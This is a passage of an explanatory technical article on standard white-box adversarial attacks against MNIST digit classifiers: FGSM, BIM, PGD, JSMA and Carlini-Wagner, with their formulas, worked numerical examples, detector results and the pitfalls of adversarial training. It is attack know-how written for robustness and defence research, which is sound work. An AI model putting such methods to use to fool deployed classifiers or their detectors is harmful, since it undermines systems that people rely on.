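# Standard white-box attacks on MNIST classifiers: FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, with next-class and least-likely-class targets

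## What is being attacked, and what does the attacker know?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a limited amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. In an image, the change can be so slight that a person sees nothing odd, or only a little noise. Researchers often test a new defence first on a small neural network that reads handwritten digits, and they have settled on four families of attack: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the Carlini-Wagner attacks (CW). All four appeared between 2014 and 2016. Many of the defences are detectors, which try to flag altered images without changing the classifier's answers.

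### The digits and the classifier

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in light strokes on a black background. US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students wrote the digits. Each image is 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total. Researchers train on 60,000 images and test on the other 10,000. The files store each pixel as one of 256 shades, which papers on attacks usually rescale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

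Most pixel values are close to one end of that scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits when pixel values vary within a range of width 0.5. They therefore let an attacker move every pixel by 0.25 in either direction. This is very large compared with the change of 0.007 that was enough to fool a classifier in their best-known example, which used a photograph.

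The classifier is typically a small convolutional network, meaning that its first layers slide little filters over the image and record how strongly each patch matches. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used one with this layout:

- two convolutional layers with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels each, then a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 block
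- two more convolutional layers with 64 filters each, then pooling again
- two fully connected layers of 200 units
- an output layer with ten values, one per digit

The classifier read 99.5% of the digits correctly. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, attacked a seven-layer network with an accuracy of 99.43%, or 57 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. That network gave its top answer an average probability of over 99%. With so few mistakes on ordinary digits, errors under attack are easy to attribute to the attack.

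### From pixels to a gradient

The last layer before the output produces ten scores, the logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If Z(x)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the image x, then

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ),

and the predicted label C(x) is the class with the largest F(x)ᵢ. Suppose there were only three classes, with logits 5, 2 and 0. The probabilities would be about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. Raise the first logit from 5 to 10 and its probability only creeps up to 0.9996. Near certainty, a large move in the logits barely shows in the probabilities, which is why it matters later whether an attack works from one or the other.

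Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on an image, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.055 if the first class is correct and 3.055 if the second is. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. The trainer changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

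An attacker can run the same machinery with the roles swapped. The weights stay fixed and the image becomes the thing to adjust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the earlier attacks in just these terms: they take the gradients that training computes anyway and use them to update the input. For an MNIST image this gradient has 784 entries. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss; a negative one means that darkening it would. To get any wrong answer at all, the attacker raises the loss for the correct digit. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that digit instead. (JSMA is a partial exception, since it uses the derivatives of the network's individual outputs and never forms a loss.)

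Computing this gradient is cheap, but it does require the architecture and the weights.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Every attack starts from a seed image x, which the network classifies correctly. Write x′ for the altered image, D(x, x′) for the distance between the two, and d for the largest distance allowed. Xu and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- **Targeted:** C(x′) = t and D(x, x′) ≤ d, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.
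- **Untargeted:** C(x′) ≠ C(x) and D(x, x′) ≤ d.

Without the limit d, an attacker could paint over a 3 until it was an 8, and the network would be right to call it an 8. Ideally, we would require that a person still sees a 3, but human perception is hard to model or test, so the distance serves as a proxy. Some attacks fix the limit in advance and try to cause a misclassification without exceeding it. Others, including the Carlini-Wagner attacks, set no limit and look for the smallest change that works, so the experimenter must decide afterwards whether the change was small enough.

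An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because, on MNIST, it can succeed with any of the nine wrong classes instead of one chosen class. Carlini and Wagner treat it as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

### Three ways to measure a change

Nearly all of this work measures distortion with one of three distances. L0 counts the changed pixels. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and a limit on it is usually written ε.

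If an attacker changes a four-pixel image from (0, 0.2, 0.9, 1) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 1), the pixel values change by 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0.

- L0 = 2, because two pixels changed.
- L2 = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = √0.25 = 0.5.
- L∞ = 0.4.

If the attacker had instead moved all four pixels by 0.25, L2 would again be 0.5, but L0 would have doubled to 4 and L∞ would have dropped to 0.25. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the distance, and each attack specifies which distance it uses.

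The gap is wider on a full MNIST image. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L∞ distance of 0.3 and an L2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, and makes the image look hazy. Flipping 30 pixels from black to white gives the maximum L∞ distance of 1 but an L2 distance of only about 5.5, and adds specks to the image. A person can still read the digit in both cases. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people, and they decline to say which of the three is best.

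Distances are also easy to misread because papers use different units. Some papers report L0 as a number of pixels, while others, including Xu and colleagues, report it as a share of all pixels. The earliest MNIST results use a root mean square per pixel, which is multiplied by 28 to get L2.

### The first attack

Those earliest results come from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that coined the term "adversarial examples". The authors put the attack as an optimisation problem. For a seed image x and a target class t, find the change r that

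minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label makes this very hard to solve directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c · (size of r) + loss(x + r, t), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises distortion. If c is too high, the search barely changes the seed image and the label stays the same. A value that is too low lets the search reach the target, but with more distortion than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c, each time using a version of the standard optimisation algorithm L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its range. The attack is named after this algorithm. Because the loss of a neural network has many local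 minima, the result is a close adversarial example but not necessarily the closest.

They tried it on several MNIST classifiers, none of them convolutional. One was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (an L2 distance of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never has the right direction.

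Szegedy and colleagues also tested the altered images on networks other than the one they had attacked. Images made against a network with 200 units per layer fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while images made against the 100-unit network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. This effect, called transfer, means that keeping a network's weights secret offers less protection. An attacker who cannot see the weights can train a substitute, attack that, and hope the altered images also fool the original network.

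L-BFGS required a lot of computation, which Goodfellow and colleagues say had made it difficult to experiment with training on adversarial examples. They introduced FGSM as a faster replacement.

### Knowing the classifier and knowing the detector

Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by what they know. The strongest attacker knows the network's architecture, weights and training data. The next knows only the architecture and weights, which is all that JSMA needs. Below them, in order, are attackers who have similar training data but not the network, attackers who can submit images and see the outputs, and attackers who have only a collection of past inputs and outputs. "White-box" usually refers to the top of this ranking, where the attacker can compute gradients on the network under attack. Carlini and Wagner explicitly assume this level of access and defend it as realistic because adversarial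 examples transfer between networks.

If a defender adds a detector, attackers can also differ in what they know about it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is in place. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and tries to get past both at once.

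Most of the attacks described below are either static, meaning they target the classifier without accounting for the detector, or adaptive, meaning they use knowledge of both.

The two kinds of knowledge are independent, so an attack can be white-box towards the classifier even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. This is the common case in tests of detectors. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, for example, the detector compares the network's output on an image with its output on simplified copies of it. The attacker has full access to the trained network but doesn't know about the copies. The term "white-box" is accurate here, but a reader who takes it to mean that the attacker knew everything will think the detector passed a much harder test than it did. Carlini and Wagner rate this zero-knowledge setting as the weakest of the three they consider.

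Papers differ in what they mean by "white-box". The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) defines white-box attacks by knowledge of the classifier and lists knowledge of the detector separately. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the defence. It calls an attacker who is unaware of the defence "black-box", even though that attacker generates the examples on the undefended network. Even Carlini and Wagner used "white-box" for access to the network in 2016 and for attacks on the detector in 2017. It is safer to check which gradients the attacker used than to rely on the label.

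### The attacks and the two targets

A targeted attack needs a rule for picking the target, and Xu and colleagues ran each of theirs with two:

- **Next:** the true digit plus one, with 9 going to 0.
- **LL (least likely):** the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the seed image.

The MNIST experiments use ten attack settings. JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks each run with both next-class and least-likely-class targets, which makes eight, and FGSM and BIM run without a target. The experiments leave out DeepFool, another untargeted attack in the collection, because people couldn't recognise its images. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio developed BIM. L-BFGS comes first in the table because the other attacks developed from it.

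| Attack | Year | Authors | Distance | Targeted? | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | L2 | Yes | Search for the nearest image with the target label, at a price c per unit of distortion |
| FGSM | 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | L∞ | No | Move every pixel by ε, in one step, in the direction that raises the loss |
| JSMA | 2015 | Papernot and colleagues | L0 | Yes | Make large changes to the few pixels that most favour the target |
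| BIM | 2016 | Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio | L∞ | No | Take many small FGSM steps and keep every pixel within ε of the seed image |
| CW2 | 2016 | Carlini and Wagner | L2 | Yes | Minimise the squared L2 distance plus a penalty computed from the logits |
| CW∞ | 2016 | Carlini and Wagner | L∞ | Yes | Lower a cap on the change to any pixel until no solution is left |
| CW0 | 2016 | Carlini and Wagner | L0 | Yes | Run CW2 repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least |

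## How do the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method work?

### One step, every pixel

FGSM replaces the slow L-BFGS search with a single step. Write J(x, y) for the cross-entropy loss on an image x whose correct class is y, and g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. If an attacker adds a small change η to the image, the loss is roughly

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ.

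The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Because this limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can settle each pixel on its own. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The whole attack is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

and it costs one pass of backpropagation.

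The sign discards the size of the gradient. A pixel with a gradient of 0.5 and a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 both move by the full ε, because an L∞ limit caps how far each pixel can move but not how many pixels can move. Under an L2 limit, the best step would be proportional to g, and the second pixel would hardly move. FGSM therefore leaves a haze over the whole image, including the background.

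The formula can also push pixels outside the valid range of 0 to 1. With ε = 0.3, for example, a black pixel with a negative gradient would end up at −0.3. The usual remedy is to clip such values to 0 or 1. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes this clipping as optional in CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks. The choice matters more for MNIST than for photographs because so many MNIST pixels start at 0 or 1, where clipping cancels any change that would take them out of range.

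### Why small changes add up

Consider a linear classifier that computes a score w · x, with one weight per pixel. The FGSM change shifts this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and ε is 0.3, the shift over 784 pixels is

0.3 × 0.01 × 784 ≈ 2.35.

Each pixel contributes only about 0.003, but together the pixels lower a score of 1.5 to −0.85. A logistic classifier turns these scores into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.30, so the predicted class changes.

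Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect. If every weight were 0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical shift would be about 0.08, which is 28 times smaller than with the right directions. The advantage of choosing the right directions also grows with the number of pixels. An image twice as wide and twice as tall, with weights of the same average size, would give a shift of 9.4 for the same ε.

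Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact here because the score is linear, so no other change within the limit increases the loss more. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person would not recognize the pattern it added as related to 3s or 7s.

On all ten digits, again at ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers. Combining twelve maxout networks hardly helped. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images made against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made against only one of them.

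Later papers often use ε = 0.3 on MNIST. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that FGSM at this strength cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. An ε much higher than this isn't useful because, as they point out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which fools every classifier.

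### Are networks vulnerable because they are too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this arithmetic that deep networks are easy to fool because their components behave almost linearly, a property designers choose because it makes networks easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

The success of such a crude attack was part of their evidence for the linear account. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points in the input space and so behaves very differently from a linear model. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. The linear account could also explain transfer, since models trained on the same digits should end up with similar weights and be vulnerable to changes in the same directions. When the maxout network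 and the softmax classifier both misclassified an altered image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF and maxout networks chose the same wrong digit in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), by Tanay and Griffin, disputes the linear explanation and proposes that adversarial examples exist where the boundary between two classes runs close to the training data. A more direct objection comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which examines networks made of many linear pieces. In these networks, a seed image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction does. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie on the same piece.

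That seems to refute the strict version of the claim. But FGSM only needs the gradient at the seed image to still point roughly uphill at a distance of ε, which is possible even if the surface has many small bends. This is a modest assumption when ε is 0.007, as in the famous photograph, but a much stronger one when ε is 0.3.

### Many small steps

BIM relies less on that assumption because it recomputes the gradient as it goes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it as

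x′₀ = x, and x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip{x′ₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₙ, y))},

where α is the step size. As an algorithm:

1. Start with the seed image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct class at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every pixel so that it is within ε of its value in the seed image and between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

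If a pixel starts at 0.05, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, its value must stay between 0 and 0.35. The signs below are invented to show both kinds of clipping.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | + | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | + | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | + | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | + | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 6 | − | 0.25 | 0.25 |

FGSM would have used only the first sign and left this pixel black. The sign changed after step 1 because all the other pixels had changed too, and the best direction for one pixel depends on the rest of the image.

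Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255. They set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 steps when ε is 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let a pixel reach the edge of its range without too much computation. An ε of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale is 76.5 on theirs, so the rule would give about 80 steps. Papers on MNIST usually take fewer, larger steps.

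A result for "BIM at ε = 0.3" is hard to interpret without α and the number of steps. If α times the number of steps is less than ε, no pixel can change by the full ε, and if α is too large, the attack loses the benefit of small steps. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) describe iterative attacks of this kind as highly sensitive to the step size unless the attacker repeats them from several starting points.

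The original paper is also the safer source for the BIM formula. Xu and colleagues write it with the clipping applied to the step instead of the updated image. If this only limits each step to ε, several steps can add up to more than ε. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) uses ε for both the step size and the overall limit. Taken literally, its formula would make the first step a complete FGSM attack.

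### What the extra steps gain

Suppose that moving one pixel by a distance d changes the loss to 1 + 2d − 10d². The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel by the full 0.3. The loss falls from 1 to 0.7, which makes the image easier to classify correctly. BIM with α = 0.05 moves the pixel to d = 0.05, where the slope is still positive, and then to d = 0.10, where the slope is zero. The pixel stays there, at the peak, with a loss of 1.1.

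FGSM overshoots in the same way on real loss functions. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, along the directions that one-step and many-step attacks found. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the seed image, but the many-step attack always reached a higher loss at the edge of the permitted range. One of these networks correctly classified 27.5% of FGSM images, but only 1.2% of images made with seven smaller steps and the same ε.

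On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues found that FGSM reduced their convolutional network's accuracy to 5.87%, at an average L2 distance of 6.22. BIM, when stopped at the first success, reduced accuracy to zero at an average distance of only 2.62. FGSM fixes the distance in advance, whether or not the image needs that much change, whereas BIM can stop early.

More steps take more computation, since each needs its own gradient, and the resulting images can be less likely to fool other networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured this transfer between networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Of the FGSM images that fooled one network, 56% also fooled a second network of the same design, compared with 46% for BIM. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks produce images fitted too closely to the particular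 network under attack. An attacker without access to the weights might therefore do better with FGSM.

### Aiming at a chosen class

Both attacks as described so far are untargeted. To aim at a class t, the attacker puts t in place of y and steps downhill instead of uphill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

BIM changes in the same way, with α in place of ε and the same clipping. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, compares the untargeted attacks to undoing the network's training. The targeted version resembles training on a mislabelled image, except that the attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights.

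Kurakin and colleagues used this version with the least likely class as t and treated it as a separate method from BIM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents another attack library, instead describes the original BIM as a targeted attack towards the least likely class.

### Stopping early or running on

An attacker who uses BIM still has to decide when to stop, and papers on detectors often test two answers. Feinman and colleagues introduced them in their 2017 paper, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used both again:

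- **BIM-a** stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes.
- **BIM-b** runs for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the point where most images have crossed the boundary, and so pushes them deep into the wrong class.

The two can look very different to a detector. Feinman and colleagues built one that combines density and uncertainty. Density measures how similar the network's last hidden layer's response to the image is to its responses to training images of the predicted class. Uncertainty measures how much the network's output varies when some of its units are randomly switched off. They scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random unaltered or merely noisy one. Guessing would give 50%.

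| Attack | Average L2 distance on MNIST | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22 | 90.6% | 72.2% |
| BIM-a | 2.62 | 97.2% | 81.1% |
| BIM-b | 5.37 | 82.1% | 95.4% |

On MNIST, the detector catches BIM-a much more easily than BIM-b, even though BIM-a changes the image by about half as much. On CIFAR-10, BIM-b is easier to detect.

The separate uncertainty and density measurements suggest why. The network's uncertainty is high near a class boundary, and on MNIST it was higher than for the seed image in 99.2% of BIM-a images. This figure was only 60.7% for BIM-b, because many of those images were far inside the wrong class, where the network's prediction is stable. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose in only 4.0% of BIM-b images, but the density measurement fell in 98.8% of them, which probably made them detectable. If a paper reports a single detection rate for BIM without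 saying when the attack stopped, readers can't tell which case it describes.

### PGD is BIM from a random start

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard optimisation method: take a step, and if it leaves the permitted region, move to the nearest point inside. Mądry and colleagues adopted it as their main attack. It differs from BIM in where it begins. Instead of the seed image itself, PGD starts from

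x′₀ = x + u,

where the attacker draws each entry of u at random between −ε and ε. The steps that follow are the same.

PGD projects the image to the nearest permitted one, which under an L∞ limit is the image with each pixel clipped to its own range, as in BIM. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe PGD as BIM with random starts, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements BIM as PGD without a random start. Some descriptions still treat projection as a second difference between the two attacks. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for example, says that PGD projects the image back into the permitted region "instead of clipping".

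A random start lets the attacker run the attack many times on one image and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. From these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do significantly better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand the others. They acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

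Their MNIST settings were ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. A network they trained on PGD images made this way correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits, 95.6% of FGSM images and 93.2% of images from a single PGD run. With 100 steps and 20 random starts per image, accuracy fell to 89.3%. Testing this network with FGSM alone would have put its error rate under attack at 4.4%, but stronger versions of much the same attack showed that it was at least 10.7%.

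For a single run with many steps, the random start matters little. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start weakens a one-step attack but has very little effect on PGD with many steps. BIM and PGD should therefore give similar results against an undefended network when they use the same ε, α and number of steps.

### When a network learns to recognise the attack

The weakness of a one-step attack is most harmful in adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples. Adversarial training with FGSM seemed at first to work well. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training of a maxout network, its error rate on new FGSM images dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%.

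Kurakin and colleagues then trained a network on FGSM images from ImageNet. Unexpectedly, it correctly classified 88.7% of photographs that FGSM had altered with an ε of 8/255, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared with BIM, presumably because its changes are more varied.

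"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it also leaked labels. At ε = 0.3, it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images. That was too few to raise accuracy under attack above accuracy on ordinary digits, so nobody had noticed the leak.

It is less certain that the true label causes this effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in networks trained on images made without the true label, and treats it as a natural result of one-step adversarial training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* also reports it after training with steps towards the least likely class, which do not need the true label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) suggests a different cause, that one-step training can favour networks whose loss curves so much near the training images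 that a linear approximation no longer describes it. The gradient at the seed image is then a poor guide to which changes would raise the loss, so FGSM fails even though damaging changes still exist close by.

Both mechanisms may contribute, but the second is more worrying for anyone who tests a defence. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images. It then classified 90.9% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 87.4% of ordinary images, but seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

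Kurakin and colleagues recommend against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness, and suggest using the class the network predicts instead. The two labels are the same for a correctly classified seed image, so the substitution changes nothing in tests that use only such images. Running BIM or PGD at the same ε is a useful check in those tests. If they succeed where FGSM fails, the network has learned to resist only FGSM's single step.

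## How does the saliency map attack choose pixels?

JSMA turns a few dozen pixels fully white and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas FGSM and BIM slightly change nearly every pixel. JSMA aims for a small L0 distance, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes, so it can change each chosen pixel as much as possible. There are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to pick 32 pixels out of 784, too many to search exhaustively, so JSMA picks them greedily, two at a time.

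### The Jacobian

Papernot and colleagues rank the pixels using the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. For an MNIST classifier, it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, each giving the rate at which one digit's score changes as one pixel gets brighter.

FGSM uses a single loss that combines the ten outputs into one number, while the Jacobian shows how each pixel affects each digit's score separately. An attacker can therefore see that brightening a certain pixel would raise the score for 3 almost as much as the score for 8, which makes that pixel a poor choice if the target is 8.

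Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the forward derivative because they compute it layer by layer from input to output. One pass of backpropagation per class gives the same matrix. They illustrate it with a tiny two-input network trained to compute logical AND. The network outputs 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply in this region and is close to zero near the corners of the input space, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

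### Scoring one pixel

A saliency map gives each pixel a score for its influence on the network's prediction. Researchers first used such maps to visualise how networks classify images. JSMA adapts the idea to a target class t. With Z(x)ⱼ as the logit of class j, the score of pixel i is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂Z(x)ₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Z(x)ⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0,

S(x, t)[i] = ∂Z(x)ₜ/∂xᵢ · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Z(x)ⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise.

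The first line excludes any pixel that, if brightened, would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other nine digits. The second line multiplies the two effects, so a pixel ranks high if brightening it raises the target's score a lot, lowers the others' combined score a lot, or both. To darken pixels instead, an attacker reverses both inequalities.

### Why the attack looks at pairs

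Few pixels pass both tests alone. JSMA therefore adds up the effects of two pixels, p and q, and applies the tests to the sums:

α = Σᵢ∈{p,q} ∂Z(x)ₜ/∂xᵢ

β = Σᵢ∈{p,q} Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Z(x)ⱼ/∂xᵢ

Here α is the pair's effect on the target and β is its effect on all the other classes together. The best pair is the one with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. The full attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
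2. Compute α and β for every pair of pixels still available.
3. Set both pixels of the best pair to 1, which is white.
4. Remove those two pixels from the search.
5. Stop if the network now predicts the target, if the pixel budget is spent, or if no usable pair is left. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Step 4 means the attack never undoes a choice, even if a pixel chosen in an early round later turns out to be useless.

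An invented example with three classes and four black pixels shows what pairing pixels adds. The logits are 5 for the current class, 2 for the target and 0 for the third class. The table gives the derivative of each logit with respect to each pixel.

| Pixel | Current class | Target | Third class | Sum without the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | −3 | −0.2 | −1 | −4 |
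| C | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Taken singly, only C passes both tests. A is excellent for the target but raises the other classes by a total of 0.2, and B cuts the other classes heavily but costs the target 0.2. The pairs look different:

| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.8 | −3.8 | 6.84 |
| A, C | 3.0 | −0.8 | 2.40 |
| A, D | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B, C | 0.8 | −5.0 | 4.00 |
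| B, D | 0.3 | −3.0 | 0.90 |
| C, D | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

JSMA turns A and B white. If the derivatives stayed constant, the logits would become 1, 3.8 and 0.2, and the network would predict the target after one round. A version that chose one pixel at a time would start with C, reach logits of 4.5, 3 and −0.5, and then get stuck because none of the other three pixels qualifies. On a real network the derivatives change, so step 1 recomputes them in every round.

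Searching for pixels in pairs greatly increases the number of candidates the attack must score. An MNIST image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, which a computer can score quickly. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per adversarial example. An ImageNet photograph of the size that Carlini and Wagner used has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. These form about 36 billion pairs, roughly 117,000 times as many as in an MNIST image, and the attack has to search them again in every round. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on such images. They report that its success rate falls dramatically without the pair search.

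### The original experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. Their version had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters of 5 × 5 pixels, each layer followed by pooling, then a hidden layer of 500 units and a softmax output. It classified 99.41% of the test digits correctly.

The attack was tested on 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. Each image was aimed at all nine wrong digits, which made 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels. At two pixels per round, this allows 56 rounds and 112 changed pixels.

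The attack reached its target in 97.10% of cases, and success rates on the three sets differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. The average over all attacks was 4.44%, since a failed attack usually changes pixels until it reaches the limit. Papernot and colleagues set that limit at 14.5% after they saw that a higher one barely raised the success rate. Some pairs of digits were much harder to attack than others.

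Darkening pixels worked less well than brightening them. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks, and the successful ones changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network with less information to misinterpret. There are also fewer pixels to darken, because most of an MNIST image is already black.

They then paid people online to look at the images. Participants named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. With up to 14.29% of the pixels turned white, they still named about 90% correctly, but beyond that point accuracy dropped to 71%. Since the average attack changed only 4% of the pixels, most of the altered digits should have stayed readable. The paper also concludes that people cannot perceive the changes, but the experiment didn't test this. Isolated white specks on a black background are not hard to spot, and participants only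 had to say whether they saw a digit and which one, not whether the image had been altered.

The specks are also easy for a program to detect. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and found that the total was always higher for their adversarial examples than for ordinary digits. They did not expect such a simple test to work reliably elsewhere. Their result suggests that a detector may catch JSMA on MNIST by picking up specks, without having learned anything general about adversarial examples.

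### Logits or probabilities?

In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues wrote their formulas with the softmax probabilities F, but the code that produced their results used the logits. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner named the two versions JSMA-Z (logits) and JSMA-F (probabilities).

Wiyatno and Xu, whose variants are discussed below, put a plus or minus sign in an attack's name to show whether it brightens or darkens pixels. They call Carlini and Wagner's JSMA-F "JSMA+F" and use "JSMA-F" for a darkening attack.

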